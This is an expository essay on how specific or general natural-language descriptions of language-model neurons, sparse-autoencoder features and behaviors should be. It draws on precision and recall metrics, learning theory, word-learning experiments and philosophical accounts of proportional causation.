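# The right level of abstraction in natural-language explanations of AI model behavior

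## What makes a description too narrow, too broad or merely correlated

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, and nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned. They often summarize what a part of the network responds to in a short description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s" (both from Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Other people may then rely on these descriptions to judge whether a model is safe or biased, or to decide which part of it to edit.

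A description is too narrow if it leaves out inputs it should cover, and too broad if it includes inputs it shouldn't. It is merely correlated if it names something that only accompanied the real cause in the texts the researchers happened to use.

### Neurons, features and behaviors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that successive layers transform. A neuron is one position in an intermediate layer. It produces one number for each token, called its activation, and Feldhus and Kopf count the neuron as firing when that number is positive. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual explanation is that a model has to store far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons.

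Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull those combinations apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this form:

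z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the offset b_pre to reduce the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂. Each entry of z is a feature. The largest autoencoder in that work, which OpenAI trained on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million features.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a unit can be any function that returns one number per input, so neurons and features are both units. A behavior of the whole model also qualifies once somebody has decided what counts as showing it. Refusal, for example, can be recorded as a yes or a no for every prompt. "Target" here means the neuron, feature or behavior that a description is about.

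### The explanation pipeline

People couldn't describe millions of features by hand, so the procedure is automated. It dates to 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. More than 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but most scored poorly.

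Later systems have kept the outline and changed the parts. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version that runs as follows:

1. Run the model and its sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, give an explainer (here the language model Llama 3.1 70B) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The explainer returns a short phrase.
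3. Give the phrase to a judge, also a language model, along with other excerpts. Some of these set off the feature and some do not, and the judge has to tell which is which.

One example is a feature that fires on excerpts such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer described it as "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". That description fits both excerpts, but so does "going back", which covers far fewer texts. The two excerpts give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

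How broad a description is depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer receives. When Paulo and colleagues drew them only from a feature's strongest activations, the descriptions tended to be narrow. One described buffers, things that separate or shield. Excerpts from that feature's whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered these raised the judge's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. The wider sample gave better scores on average, but it can also lead to a description that is too vague. For a feature that fires on talk of food, the description based on the strongest activations scored 0.89. The wider sample led to a description about words near prepositions, articles and possessives, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing.

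*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a significant gain in performance from instructing the explainer to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest feature at the appropriate level of granularity. The prompt doesn't define "appropriate", so the explainer has to judge the level itself.

Published descriptions are still patchy. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up four features of Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, in the public database Neuronpedia. Three had no recorded activations to check a description against, and one of those also had no description. The fourth had both, but its description did not clearly fit its strongest examples, which were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Four features are a tiny sample, though they were the ones the project had ranked as most important for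 its purposes.

### A description as a set of inputs

We can say exactly how a description is wrong only once we know what it claims. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reads a description as a claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that the description picks out. The set of inputs that a description is true of is called its extension. The extension of "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of referring to those years, so any real test has to use a finite sample. The description is too broad if the neuron doesn't activate on "2001", and too narrow if the neuron activates on "pizza".

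Neither the set of inputs that match a description nor the set that count as firing has a perfectly sharp boundary. English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end points, and Huang and colleagues remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". An activation is a number, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as firing. Huang and colleagues accept any positive value, while Oikarinen and colleagues take a top fraction of activations, such as the top 5%. Raising the cut-off leaves fewer inputs that count as firing, so a description that looked exact can look too broad with the same wording.

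Two sets can relate to each other in only a few ways. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) described these for a game in which a player tries to find a hidden rule about triples of numbers. Suppose the player always guesses "increasing by 2". The table compares this guess with different hidden rules. The last row is an addition to their examples.

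| Hidden rule | Guess compared with the rule | Where the guess goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| increasing by 2 | equal | nowhere |
| increasing | subset, too narrow | leaves out 2, 4, 7 |
| consecutive even numbers | superset, too broad | wrongly covers 1, 3, 5 |
| three even numbers | partial overlap | leaves out 4, 6, 2 and wrongly covers 1, 3, 5 |
| decreasing | disjoint | wrongly covers every triple it covers |

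How a guess relates to the true rule determines which tests can expose the error. Suppose a player guesses "increasing by 2". If the hidden rule is "increasing", testing triples that increase by 2 will never produce a counterexample, because all the counterexamples are triples that don't fit the guess. If the rule is "consecutive even numbers", all the counterexamples fit the guess, so testing triples that increase by 2 can expose the error.

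Common faults in descriptions of units are cases of these relations. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron responds to any of several concepts, so a description that names only one is too narrow. "Bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two more examples of descriptions that are too broad. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as web development instructions, but the feature responds to the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit the label did not activate it at all. A baseline description of another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "hates" is a third-person singular verb, this wrong description is true of every input that activates the feature. The paper chose both cases to show the strengths of its own explainer, so they are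 weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

### Precision, recall and the pets neuron

Three fractions measure these relations. A is the set of test inputs that trigger the target, and D is the set that the description covers.

- Recall is the share of A that the description covers, |A ∩ D| / |A|. A narrow description scores low.
- Precision is the share of D that sets off the target, |A ∩ D| / |D|. A broad description scores low.
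- Intersection over union is |A ∩ D| / |A ∪ D|, the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Either kind of error lowers it.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider an imaginary neuron that fires on pets. The test set has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three.

| Description | Images covered | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
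|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score because both cover every image that sets off the neuron. It doesn't penalize "animal" for also covering the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't set it off. Precision gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet", since both of the images that "dog" covers set off the neuron and precision doesn't penalize it for leaving out the cat. Of the three measures, only intersection over union ranks "pet" above both "animal" and "dog", because it penalizes both kinds of error.

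Recall alone is still a popular measure because it takes less work. Researchers can show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the description fits them, without collecting judgments about any other inputs. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" is too broad, but it scored highly under OpenAI's 2023 method, which they say depends disproportionately on recall. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as autoencoders grow and features become more specific.

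Some researchers swap the terms precision and recall because they treat the unit as a detector for the concept and measure how well it detects that concept. The F1 score, another common measure, combines precision and recall and always ranks descriptions in the same order as intersection over union does. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures, and most failed simple checks modeled on the pets example.

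### When a correlate scores perfectly

More than one description can score perfectly on all three fractions. On the six images, "dog or cat" scores as well as "pet", and we would need a picture of another kind of pet, such as a hamster, to tell them apart.

Suppose a unit fires on any line of text containing a digit, and the first test set comes from a cookery book. The unit fires on "200 g flour", "3 eggs" and "50 ml milk", but not on "whisk until smooth", "leave to rest" or "serve warm". The descriptions "amounts of ingredients" and "contains a digit" both cover exactly the first three lines, so both have a recall, precision and intersection over union of 1, even though the first is too narrow.

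In six lines from a novel, the unit fires on "platform 9", "born in 1962" and "a note asking for 500 g of flour", but not on "two spoons of sugar", "a pinch of salt" or "rain all afternoon". "Amounts of ingredients" covers the flour, the sugar and the salt, but the unit fires only on the flour. Recall and precision both fall to 1/3 and intersection over union to 1/5, while "contains a digit" still scores 1 on all three measures. Being an amount was a correlate that accompanied the digits in the cookery book but had no effect on the unit. Collecting more lines of the same sort from the cookery book would not have revealed this, but changing "3 eggs" to "three eggs" would have.

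A description can match exactly the inputs that trigger a behavior in one collection and only overlap with them in another, so calling it too broad or too narrow makes sense only once the relevant inputs are specified. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) report an example from the language model BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

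They trace the effect partly to the collections themselves, which occupy separate regions of the model's internal space, so each list's top examples come from a different region. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect another cause, which is that the BERT study looked only at the highest activations, and this amounts to measuring recall. The two explanations are compatible, and each is a reason to distrust a tidy pattern in one list of top examples. OpenAI had similarly warned that even high-scoring descriptions from its own method might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

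Which inputs a description should cover depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who uses the digit unit only to extract quantities from cookbooks laid out like the first one can call it a detector of ingredient amounts, which is more informative for that purpose than "contains a digit". Someone who wants to predict how the unit will behave on next year's news needs to know that it responds to digits. (Philosophers of causation have a related debate about how much detail a statement of a cause should include.) A reader who wants to steer the model may need a description of the feature's effect on the output instead of its inputs. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they could not give a simple account of the texts that activate it.

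## What learning theory says about generalizing from examples

The two excerpts about retreating and circling back fit both "going back" and a much broader description, and so would a hundred more like them. This is normal in learning theory, the mathematical study of inferring rules from examples. Many rules fit any given set of examples, so choosing how general the rule should be requires something besides the examples.

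### Why examples leave the level open

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" for the set of all hypotheses, or candidate rules, that agree with every example so far. The most specific hypotheses in this set cover as little as possible while including every positive example, and the most general cover as much as possible while excluding every negative example. Any hypothesis between these limits also agrees with all the examples.

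Suppose a hidden rule about the numbers from 1 to 100 accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, and a learner is considering "powers of two", "even numbers" and "any number". All three fit. If the rule also accepts 10, "powers of two" is eliminated. No accepted number can eliminate "any number", because that hypothesis covers them all. Only a rejected number can, such as 7, or 10, which would also eliminate "even numbers". An explainer that receives only excerpts that activate a feature has few negative examples, just the unmarked words around the marked ones.

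In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and guesses the language after each one. Every string in the language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that if a class of languages contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in the class.

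In Gold's proof, an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The adversary picks an infinite language and repeats one of its strings until the learner names the language containing only that string, which a learner that can identify every finite language must eventually do. The adversary then adds a second string, repeats the pair until the learner names the two-string language, and continues this way. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on that language. If a learner instead guesses the infinite language early and the true language is finite, no later string will contradict the guess. English descriptions raise the same problem because they include both finite lists ("retreat, circle back and nothing else") and open-ended categories. Gold also showed that learners can identify far larger classes of languages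 when they get negative examples.

Even negative examples leave some competing hypotheses possible. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives a similar example in which a child hears a Dalmatian called a "dog". The word could mean dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen later.

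Simplicity can rule out strange hypotheses only relative to some language. Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" needs a date only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". If "bleen" swaps the two colors, a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. An explainer that writes in English starts with a strong preference for categories that have short English names. That preference excludes many nonsensical hypotheses, but it can mislead when a unit responds to something that has no short English name.

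### The size principle

Gold's adversary can present examples in any order. Learners can infer more if they know how somebody chose the examples. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, assumes that each example is a random draw from the concept, with every member equally likely. Under a hypothesis h that covers |h| items, any one item then has probability 1/|h|, and n independent draws X have probability

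P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h covers all of them, and zero otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior P(h), which is how plausible the hypothesis was before any examples:

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller hypotheses the size principle. It grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In the earlier example with the numbers from 1 to 100, "powers of two" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" covers fifty. After the single example 16, the likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/50, a ratio of about 8 in favor of "powers of two". After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are 1/1,296 and 1/6,250,000, a ratio of about 4,800. In other words, if the rule were "even numbers", four random draws would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries.

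A learner also needs a prior that favors some hypotheses over others. Tenenbaum mentions the hypothesis "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which covers only the four numbers in the examples. Its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two" (a ratio of (6/4)⁴), so the learner will prefer it unless its prior is low enough to offset this. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave every possible set of items the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the list of examples itself, and the learner would never generalize.

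Tenenbaum tried the game on eight people, who rated how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong to the concept. After 16 alone, most numbers got fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little more acceptable than 9. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, ratings declined gradually, falling below one half about 2 or 3 beyond the smallest and largest examples. The decline was gradual because four examples only weakly favor a narrow range over a slightly wider one. "16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "15 to 24" covers ten, so the examples favor the narrower range by a factor of only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4.

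A model that averaged the predictions of 5,083 hypotheses, weighted by their probability, explained 91% of the variance in the ratings. Leaving out the size principle reduced this to 74%, and always choosing the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples reduced it to 47%. The ratings came from only eight people, but the last comparison is directly relevant to automated descriptions. When several levels of abstraction of similar size fit the excerpts, a single-phrase description doesn't show that the evidence hardly distinguishes them.

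### When the examples are the strongest activations

Some texts are much more common than others, so the "size" of a description of a language model unit is the share of text it covers. If the examples are drawn at random from the texts that activate the unit, a description that covers one text in 10,000 becomes ten times more likely, relative to one that covers one in 1,000, with each example that fits both. But explainers often receive the excerpts with the highest activations, which are not a random sample.

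Suppose a unit fires on texts about any pet, but most strongly on texts about dogs. Half of the pet texts are about dogs, and the 40 strongest excerpts are all about dogs. Someone who treats those excerpts as random draws from the texts the unit fires on will conclude that "dog" is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times more likely than "pet" to be the right explanation, even though "pet" is correct.

The calculation should account for how the excerpts were chosen. The 40 strongest excerpts will be about dogs whether the unit fires only on dogs or fires on all pets but most strongly on dogs. The excerpts have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so they provide no evidence for one over the other, and neither would 400 of them. This is how the feature that fires on "buff" and "Buffy" could end up with a description about buffers.

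Sampling from the whole range of activations comes closer to what the size principle assumes, but weak activations can include inputs that have little to do with the concept. Under the formula above, a hypothesis that excludes even one of the sampled inputs has zero probability, so only hypotheses broad enough to include the unrelated inputs remain possible. That could be one reason the wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles for a feature that fires on talk of food.

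### How people choose a level for a new word

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people narrow their guesses as the size principle predicts. They showed 22 students photographs with made-up names such as "fep" and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 objects. Some trials gave one example, such as a Dalmatian. Others gave three examples: three Dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds, or three different animals. Equivalent trials used vegetables and vehicles. In a later experiment, 36 children aged three to five saw toys instead of photographs, with terriers in place of the Dalmatians.

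The table shows how often people extended the word to other members of the same everyday category (e.g. other kinds of dog) and to the rest of the broad category (e.g. other animals), averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples | Adults, other dogs | Adults, other animals | Children, other dogs | Children, other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one Dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
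| three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Every Dalmatian is also a dog and an animal, so two more Dalmatians don't rule out any meaning that the first one allowed. Yet adults' use of the word for other dogs dropped from 76% with one Dalmatian to 16% with three. In the children's experiment, the experimenter named the single object three times so that children in both conditions heard the word equally often, but they narrowed the meaning only after seeing three different objects. The same distinction matters for web text, because a page can exist in many copies, and forty excerpts from those copies are closer to one example than to forty.

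In the word-learning experiments, adults who saw one Dalmatian usually took the new word to mean "dog". Eleanor Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level in 1976. They asked people to list attributes of things named at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes for furniture, many for chair, and only slightly more for kitchen chair. "Chair" therefore conveys most of what people know about the object while still covering many objects. The basic level depends on what people know, though. Rosch had expected it to be maple or oak for plants, but her participants listed hardly more attributes for those than for "tree". Children preferred the basic level less strongly than adults did, and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people may acquire the preference through experience with words. An explainer that learned from human writing may have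 the same preference, and so tend to write "dog" for a unit that fires only on Dalmatians.

Other psychologists have disputed how robust the narrowing is. Spencer, Perone and colleagues found it only when people saw the three examples together, and attributed it to memory and visual comparison. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 people, varying the details that differed between the two earlier studies. The timing of the examples mattered little, but the order of the trials mattered a lot. When one-example trials came first, the narrowing was between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations in every experiment. When three-example trials came first, it disappeared or slightly reversed, probably because people still had the earlier examples in mind.

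People also seem to consider who chose the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum describe a companion study in which a teacher who knew the word either picked all three examples or picked one and asked the learner to find two more. Learners who had picked similar objects themselves generalized more broadly, even though everyone ended up with nearly the same three examples. Generalizing more broadly is correct here, because a learner who doesn't know the word can't choose random examples of it. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank reported five attempts to replicate the result, only two of which were statistically significant on their own. Pooling all five with the original data gave an effect of about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the original estimate for adults.

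Some evidence supports the size principle outside word learning. The principle predicts that two things should seem more alike if they share a rare attribute than if they share a common one. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, estimated how much each attribute contributed to people's similarity judgments. The more objects had an attribute, the less it contributed, with an average correlation of −0.43 across 15 categories of words and a similar one for five sets of photographs. The strength of the relationship varied widely, for reasons they could not explain. They also describe a derivation by Navarro and Perfors that reaches the same preference without assuming random sampling, for learners who look for attributes shared by objects that resemble each other. People may therefore favor specific categories even when the way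 the examples were chosen gives them no reason to.

### How much data a description needs

The size principle ranks hypotheses but doesn't guarantee that the winner is accurate. Learning theorists have a simple guarantee for finite sets of hypotheses, called an Occam bound. Suppose a description is wrong about more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it gets one random input right is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it gets m independent inputs right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If there are |H| possible descriptions, the chance that at least one bad description gets everything right is at most

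|H| (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ |H| e^(−εm)

To keep this below δ, we need

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, strings of ten words. Setting ε and δ to 0.05 gives (92.1 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 1,900 examples. If someone finds a ten-word description that fits all 1,900 random examples, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

If the description was fixed before anyone looked at the test examples, then |H| is 1, its logarithm is zero, and 60 examples are enough. A description with the same wording needs more examples if it was chosen from 10⁴⁰ candidates because it fit the sample, since a few bad candidates are likely to fit a small sample by luck.

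A typical explainer sees about 40 excerpts. For ten-word descriptions, the formula then allows an error rate of 95.1/40, which is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. For one-word descriptions, it guarantees only an error rate of at most about 31%. The descriptions may still be right, because the bound covers the worst case and counts every string of words as an equal candidate, including gibberish. A refined version replaces ln |H| with ln(1/p), where p is a probability assigned to the description in advance, for example by a language model. A phrase with probability 10⁻¹² would then need about 610 examples instead of 1,900.

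Writing the description from one batch of examples and testing it on another reduces the number of examples needed. Choosing the best of 20 descriptions on the same test batch loses some of that saving, raising the number needed from 60 to 120. Real descriptions also make mistakes, and measuring an error rate takes more examples than confirming a perfect record. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating the error rate of one fixed description to within five percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 examples.

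A description can also have a low overall error rate while missing every input that activates the feature. If a feature fires on one text in 10,000, the description "nothing" is wrong only 0.01% of the time. Measuring recall and precision on separate samples avoids this problem. If the description covers all of 60 random inputs on which the feature fires, that supports a recall of at least 95%. If the feature fires on all of 60 random inputs that the description covers, that supports a precision of at least 95%.

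All of these figures assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. "Amounts of ingredients" would pass a test on 60 lines of the cookery book from the earlier example, or on 60,000, and still fail on the novel. Fixing the description in advance protects against a lucky fit but not against a change of material. If no input is more than w times as common in the new material as in the old, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of w. For example, a 5% error rate could become 50% if the inputs the description gets wrong are ten times as common. There is no such limit if the new material contains inputs that never occurred in the old.

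### Short descriptions and their exceptions

Longer descriptions can fit more of the data, but they need more evidence. Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, puts both considerations in the same unit. It measures how many bits (binary digits) it takes to write down a description and then correct its mistakes:

total length = length of the description + length of the exceptions

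The best description is the one with the smallest total length. Under the usual conversion from probabilities to code lengths, a hypothesis with prior probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so choosing the shortest description is the same as choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

Suppose we test the pets neuron on 1,000 images. It fires on 20 of them, ten showing dogs and ten showing other pets such as cats and hamsters. It doesn't fire on the rest, which include 50 wild animals and a few goldfish. Specifying a word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and specifying one of the 1,000 images takes about 10 bits.

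| Description | Total bits with one goldfish | Total bits with five goldfish |
|---|---|---|
| none, list all 20 images | 200 | 200 |
| dog | 113 | 113 |
| pet | 23 | 63 |
| pet except goldfish | 40 | 40 |
| animal | 523 | 563 |

The label "dog" requires listing the ten other pets as exceptions, and "animal" requires listing all the wild animals and goldfish. With one goldfish image, "pet" is the best label, and listing that image as an exception takes fewer bits than adding "except goldfish" to the label. Those words add about 27 bits, so they shorten the total description once there are three goldfish images.

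An instruction to choose the simplest description at the appropriate level, like the Occam's razor prompt in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't specify how many extra words are worth adding to avoid a mistake. Specifying this makes the choice explicit but not neutral, because of Goodman's difficulty: the length of a description depends on which words the vocabulary contains. The method also weights exceptions by how often they occur in the data. An auditor looking for a rare, dangerous trigger may care most about the single exception that the description with the shortest total leaves out.

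### Which tests can expose which error

More data helps only if it includes inputs that could contradict the description. In the game with number triples, checking items that fit the guess, which Klayman and Ha call positive testing, could expose a guess that was too broad but not one that was merely too narrow. The reverse is true of checking items that don't fit the guess.

Researchers who study units have usually recorded the activations, so they can also start from inputs that do or don't activate the target unit and check whether the description fits them.

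| Input to test | Can it refute a description that is too narrow? | Can it refute one that is too broad? |
|---|---|---|
| one the description covers | no | yes |
| one the description leaves out | yes | no |
| one that sets off the target | yes | no |
| one that doesn't set off the target | no | yes |

Klayman and Ha saw positive testing as often the quickest way to find a mistake when the target is rare, not as a simple bias. Suppose a unit fires on 1% of texts and its description also covers 1%, but the two agree on only 0.7% of texts. A random text that the description covers exposes an error 30% of the time. A random text that it doesn't cover exposes one only about once in 330 tries (0.3/99). Sampling texts outside the description is therefore a slow way to discover that it is too narrow. Sampling texts that activate the unit is about a hundred times faster, since 30% of those fall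 outside the description. But those texts have to come from the unit's whole range of activations, or the sample will again leave out the kinds that activate it weakly.

### Weighing descriptions written in English

Tenenbaum wrote out his hypotheses about numbers by hand, which nobody could do for every possible English phrase. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) instead used OpenAI's Codex to generate up to 100 English rules for each set of example numbers. Codex then translated each rule into a short program, which was run on the numbers from 1 to 100 to find which ones the rule covered. Each rule's weight was its prior times its likelihood, and the prediction for a new number was the total weight of the rules that covered it.

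The likelihood was a softened form of the size principle. With probability 1 − ε an example comes from the concept C, and otherwise it can be any of the 100 numbers:

P(x | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if C covers x, and ε/100 if not

This keeps one stray example from eliminating a good hypothesis. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the number 10 is added to 16, 8, 2 and 64. The strict version would rule out "powers of two", but here that hypothesis still beats "even numbers" by a factor of about 210. Adding 22 reduces the factor to 11, and a third even number that isn't a power of two puts "even numbers" ahead. A description of a noisy unit needs some allowance of this kind, and ε determines how many exceptions the narrow description can have before a broader one beats it.

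Ellis compared two priors. One used the probability that a small language model gave to each rule's wording. The other was learned from human answers and reflected which kinds of rule people find plausible. On Tenenbaum's data, the learned prior matched people's ratings very closely with only 50 to 100 proposed rules. Writing the rules in Python instead of English made the match considerably worse, which suggests that English wording carries information about which concepts people find natural. GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, without the Bayesian weighting, differed markedly from people's.

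A harder test used 112 rules about colored shapes, such as "the largest one", and learning records from 1,596 people. Participants saw small groups of shapes, guessed which ones fitted the rule, and then learned the answers, which gave them both positive and negative examples. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. Learning the prior from human answers was critical to this result. Ellis also traced some mistakes shared by people and the model to a plausible wrong rule. Both appeared to learn "the largest blue shape" when the actual rule was "the largest shape, if it is blue". The two rules differ whenever the largest shape is another color.

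Applying this method to the units of a language model would be harder for at least two reasons. First, a program can list every power of two up to 100, but there is no way to list every legal clause, so a judge would have to estimate the extension from a sample. Second, the weighting can only rank descriptions that the explainer has proposed. If all 100 proposals for the pets neuron are about breeds of dog, the calculation will pick the best breed, because "pet" was not among the proposals.

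## What theories of causation say about the right amount of detail

Changing "3 eggs" to "three eggs" would show whether the digit unit responds to digits or to amounts, because it removes the digit but keeps the amount. Philosophers of causation have long asked how much detail a causal statement should include, and their usual example is a pigeon.

### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target is scarlet, red and colored, so any of these properties might seem to be the cause. Yablo calls a cause proportional if it contains enough detail for the effect and no more, so the proportional cause here is that the target is red.

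He defines this through the idea of screening off. According to Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, one possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A survey, *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, splits the resulting condition in two:

- A cause is enough for the effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
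- A cause is required for the effect if no more general version of itself screens it off.

A proportional cause is both enough to produce its effect and required for it. If the target had been crimson instead of scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being scarlet was not required. If it had been blue, she would not have pecked, so its being colored was not enough. Its being red was both required and enough, since she would have pecked at any shade of red and at no other color.

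"Scarlet" is too narrow and "colored" is too broad, in the same sense that a description of a unit can be. But recall and precision are measured on collected inputs, while proportionality also depends on inputs that could have occurred. If the only red things in Sophie's loft are scarlet, "scarlet" and "red" score equally well on everything in the loft, though painting a target crimson would distinguish them.

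Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with "the scarlet color caused the pecking". *Part I* distinguishes three views: the sentence is false, it is true but explains less, or it is true but misleading to say. For a description of a unit, the answer depends on how people read it. The description "dogs" is true of the pets neuron if it means that dogs activate the neuron, but false if it means that the neuron fires on "all and only" dogs, which is how Huang and colleagues would read it.

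### Which changes make a difference

The philosopher James Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions. An intervention on X is a controlled change to X that can affect an outcome Y only through X. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018), X causes Y in given background conditions if at least one intervention on X would change Y. This condition is easy to satisfy. Changing the target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, so both "scarlet" and "red" count as causes.

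They differ in what they imply about other changes. In the table, each one is read as a claim that Sophie pecks at everything it covers and nothing else.

| Change to the scarlet target | What Sophie does | Prediction from "scarlet" | Prediction from "red" | Prediction from "colored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make it crimson | pecks | no peck | peck | peck |
| make it blue | doesn't peck | no peck | no peck | peck |
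| make it colorless | doesn't peck | no peck | no peck | no peck |

Woodward reads the claim that scarlet caused the pecking more leniently, as saying that some change away from scarlet would stop it. Read this way, the claim is true but leaves out what would happen with crimson. He therefore separates falsity (claiming a dependence that doesn't exist) from omission (leaving out one that does). A claim can leave out more or less, so on his account proportionality comes in degrees. Other things being equal, he would choose, among claims that pass the minimal test, the one that shows more fully what the effect depends on.

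### Stability and breadth

Sophie will not peck at a red target in the dark. As Franklin-Hall (2016) notes in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, the link between red and pecking depends on light and an intact nerve path from the eye to the brain. Woodward calls a causal relation stable to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions like these changed.

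Breadth is how much text a description covers. A broader description isn't always better. For example, "animal" is broader than "pet" but wrong for the pets neuron. A proportional description can be very narrow. The right description of the feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles covers almost no text.

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) gives an example of a description that is precise but not broad. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a network to classify rotated handwritten digits, then used three methods to pick six typical images of each digit. The method that picked the most representative images also picked the least varied ones. Its examples of the digit 4 suggest that a 4 has a thin stroke and an open top. That rule may be right about the images it covers, but another method picked a 4 with a closed top.

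These properties do not always occur together. Suppose, for example, that the digit unit fires on digits only in English texts, and that all the tests so far have used English.

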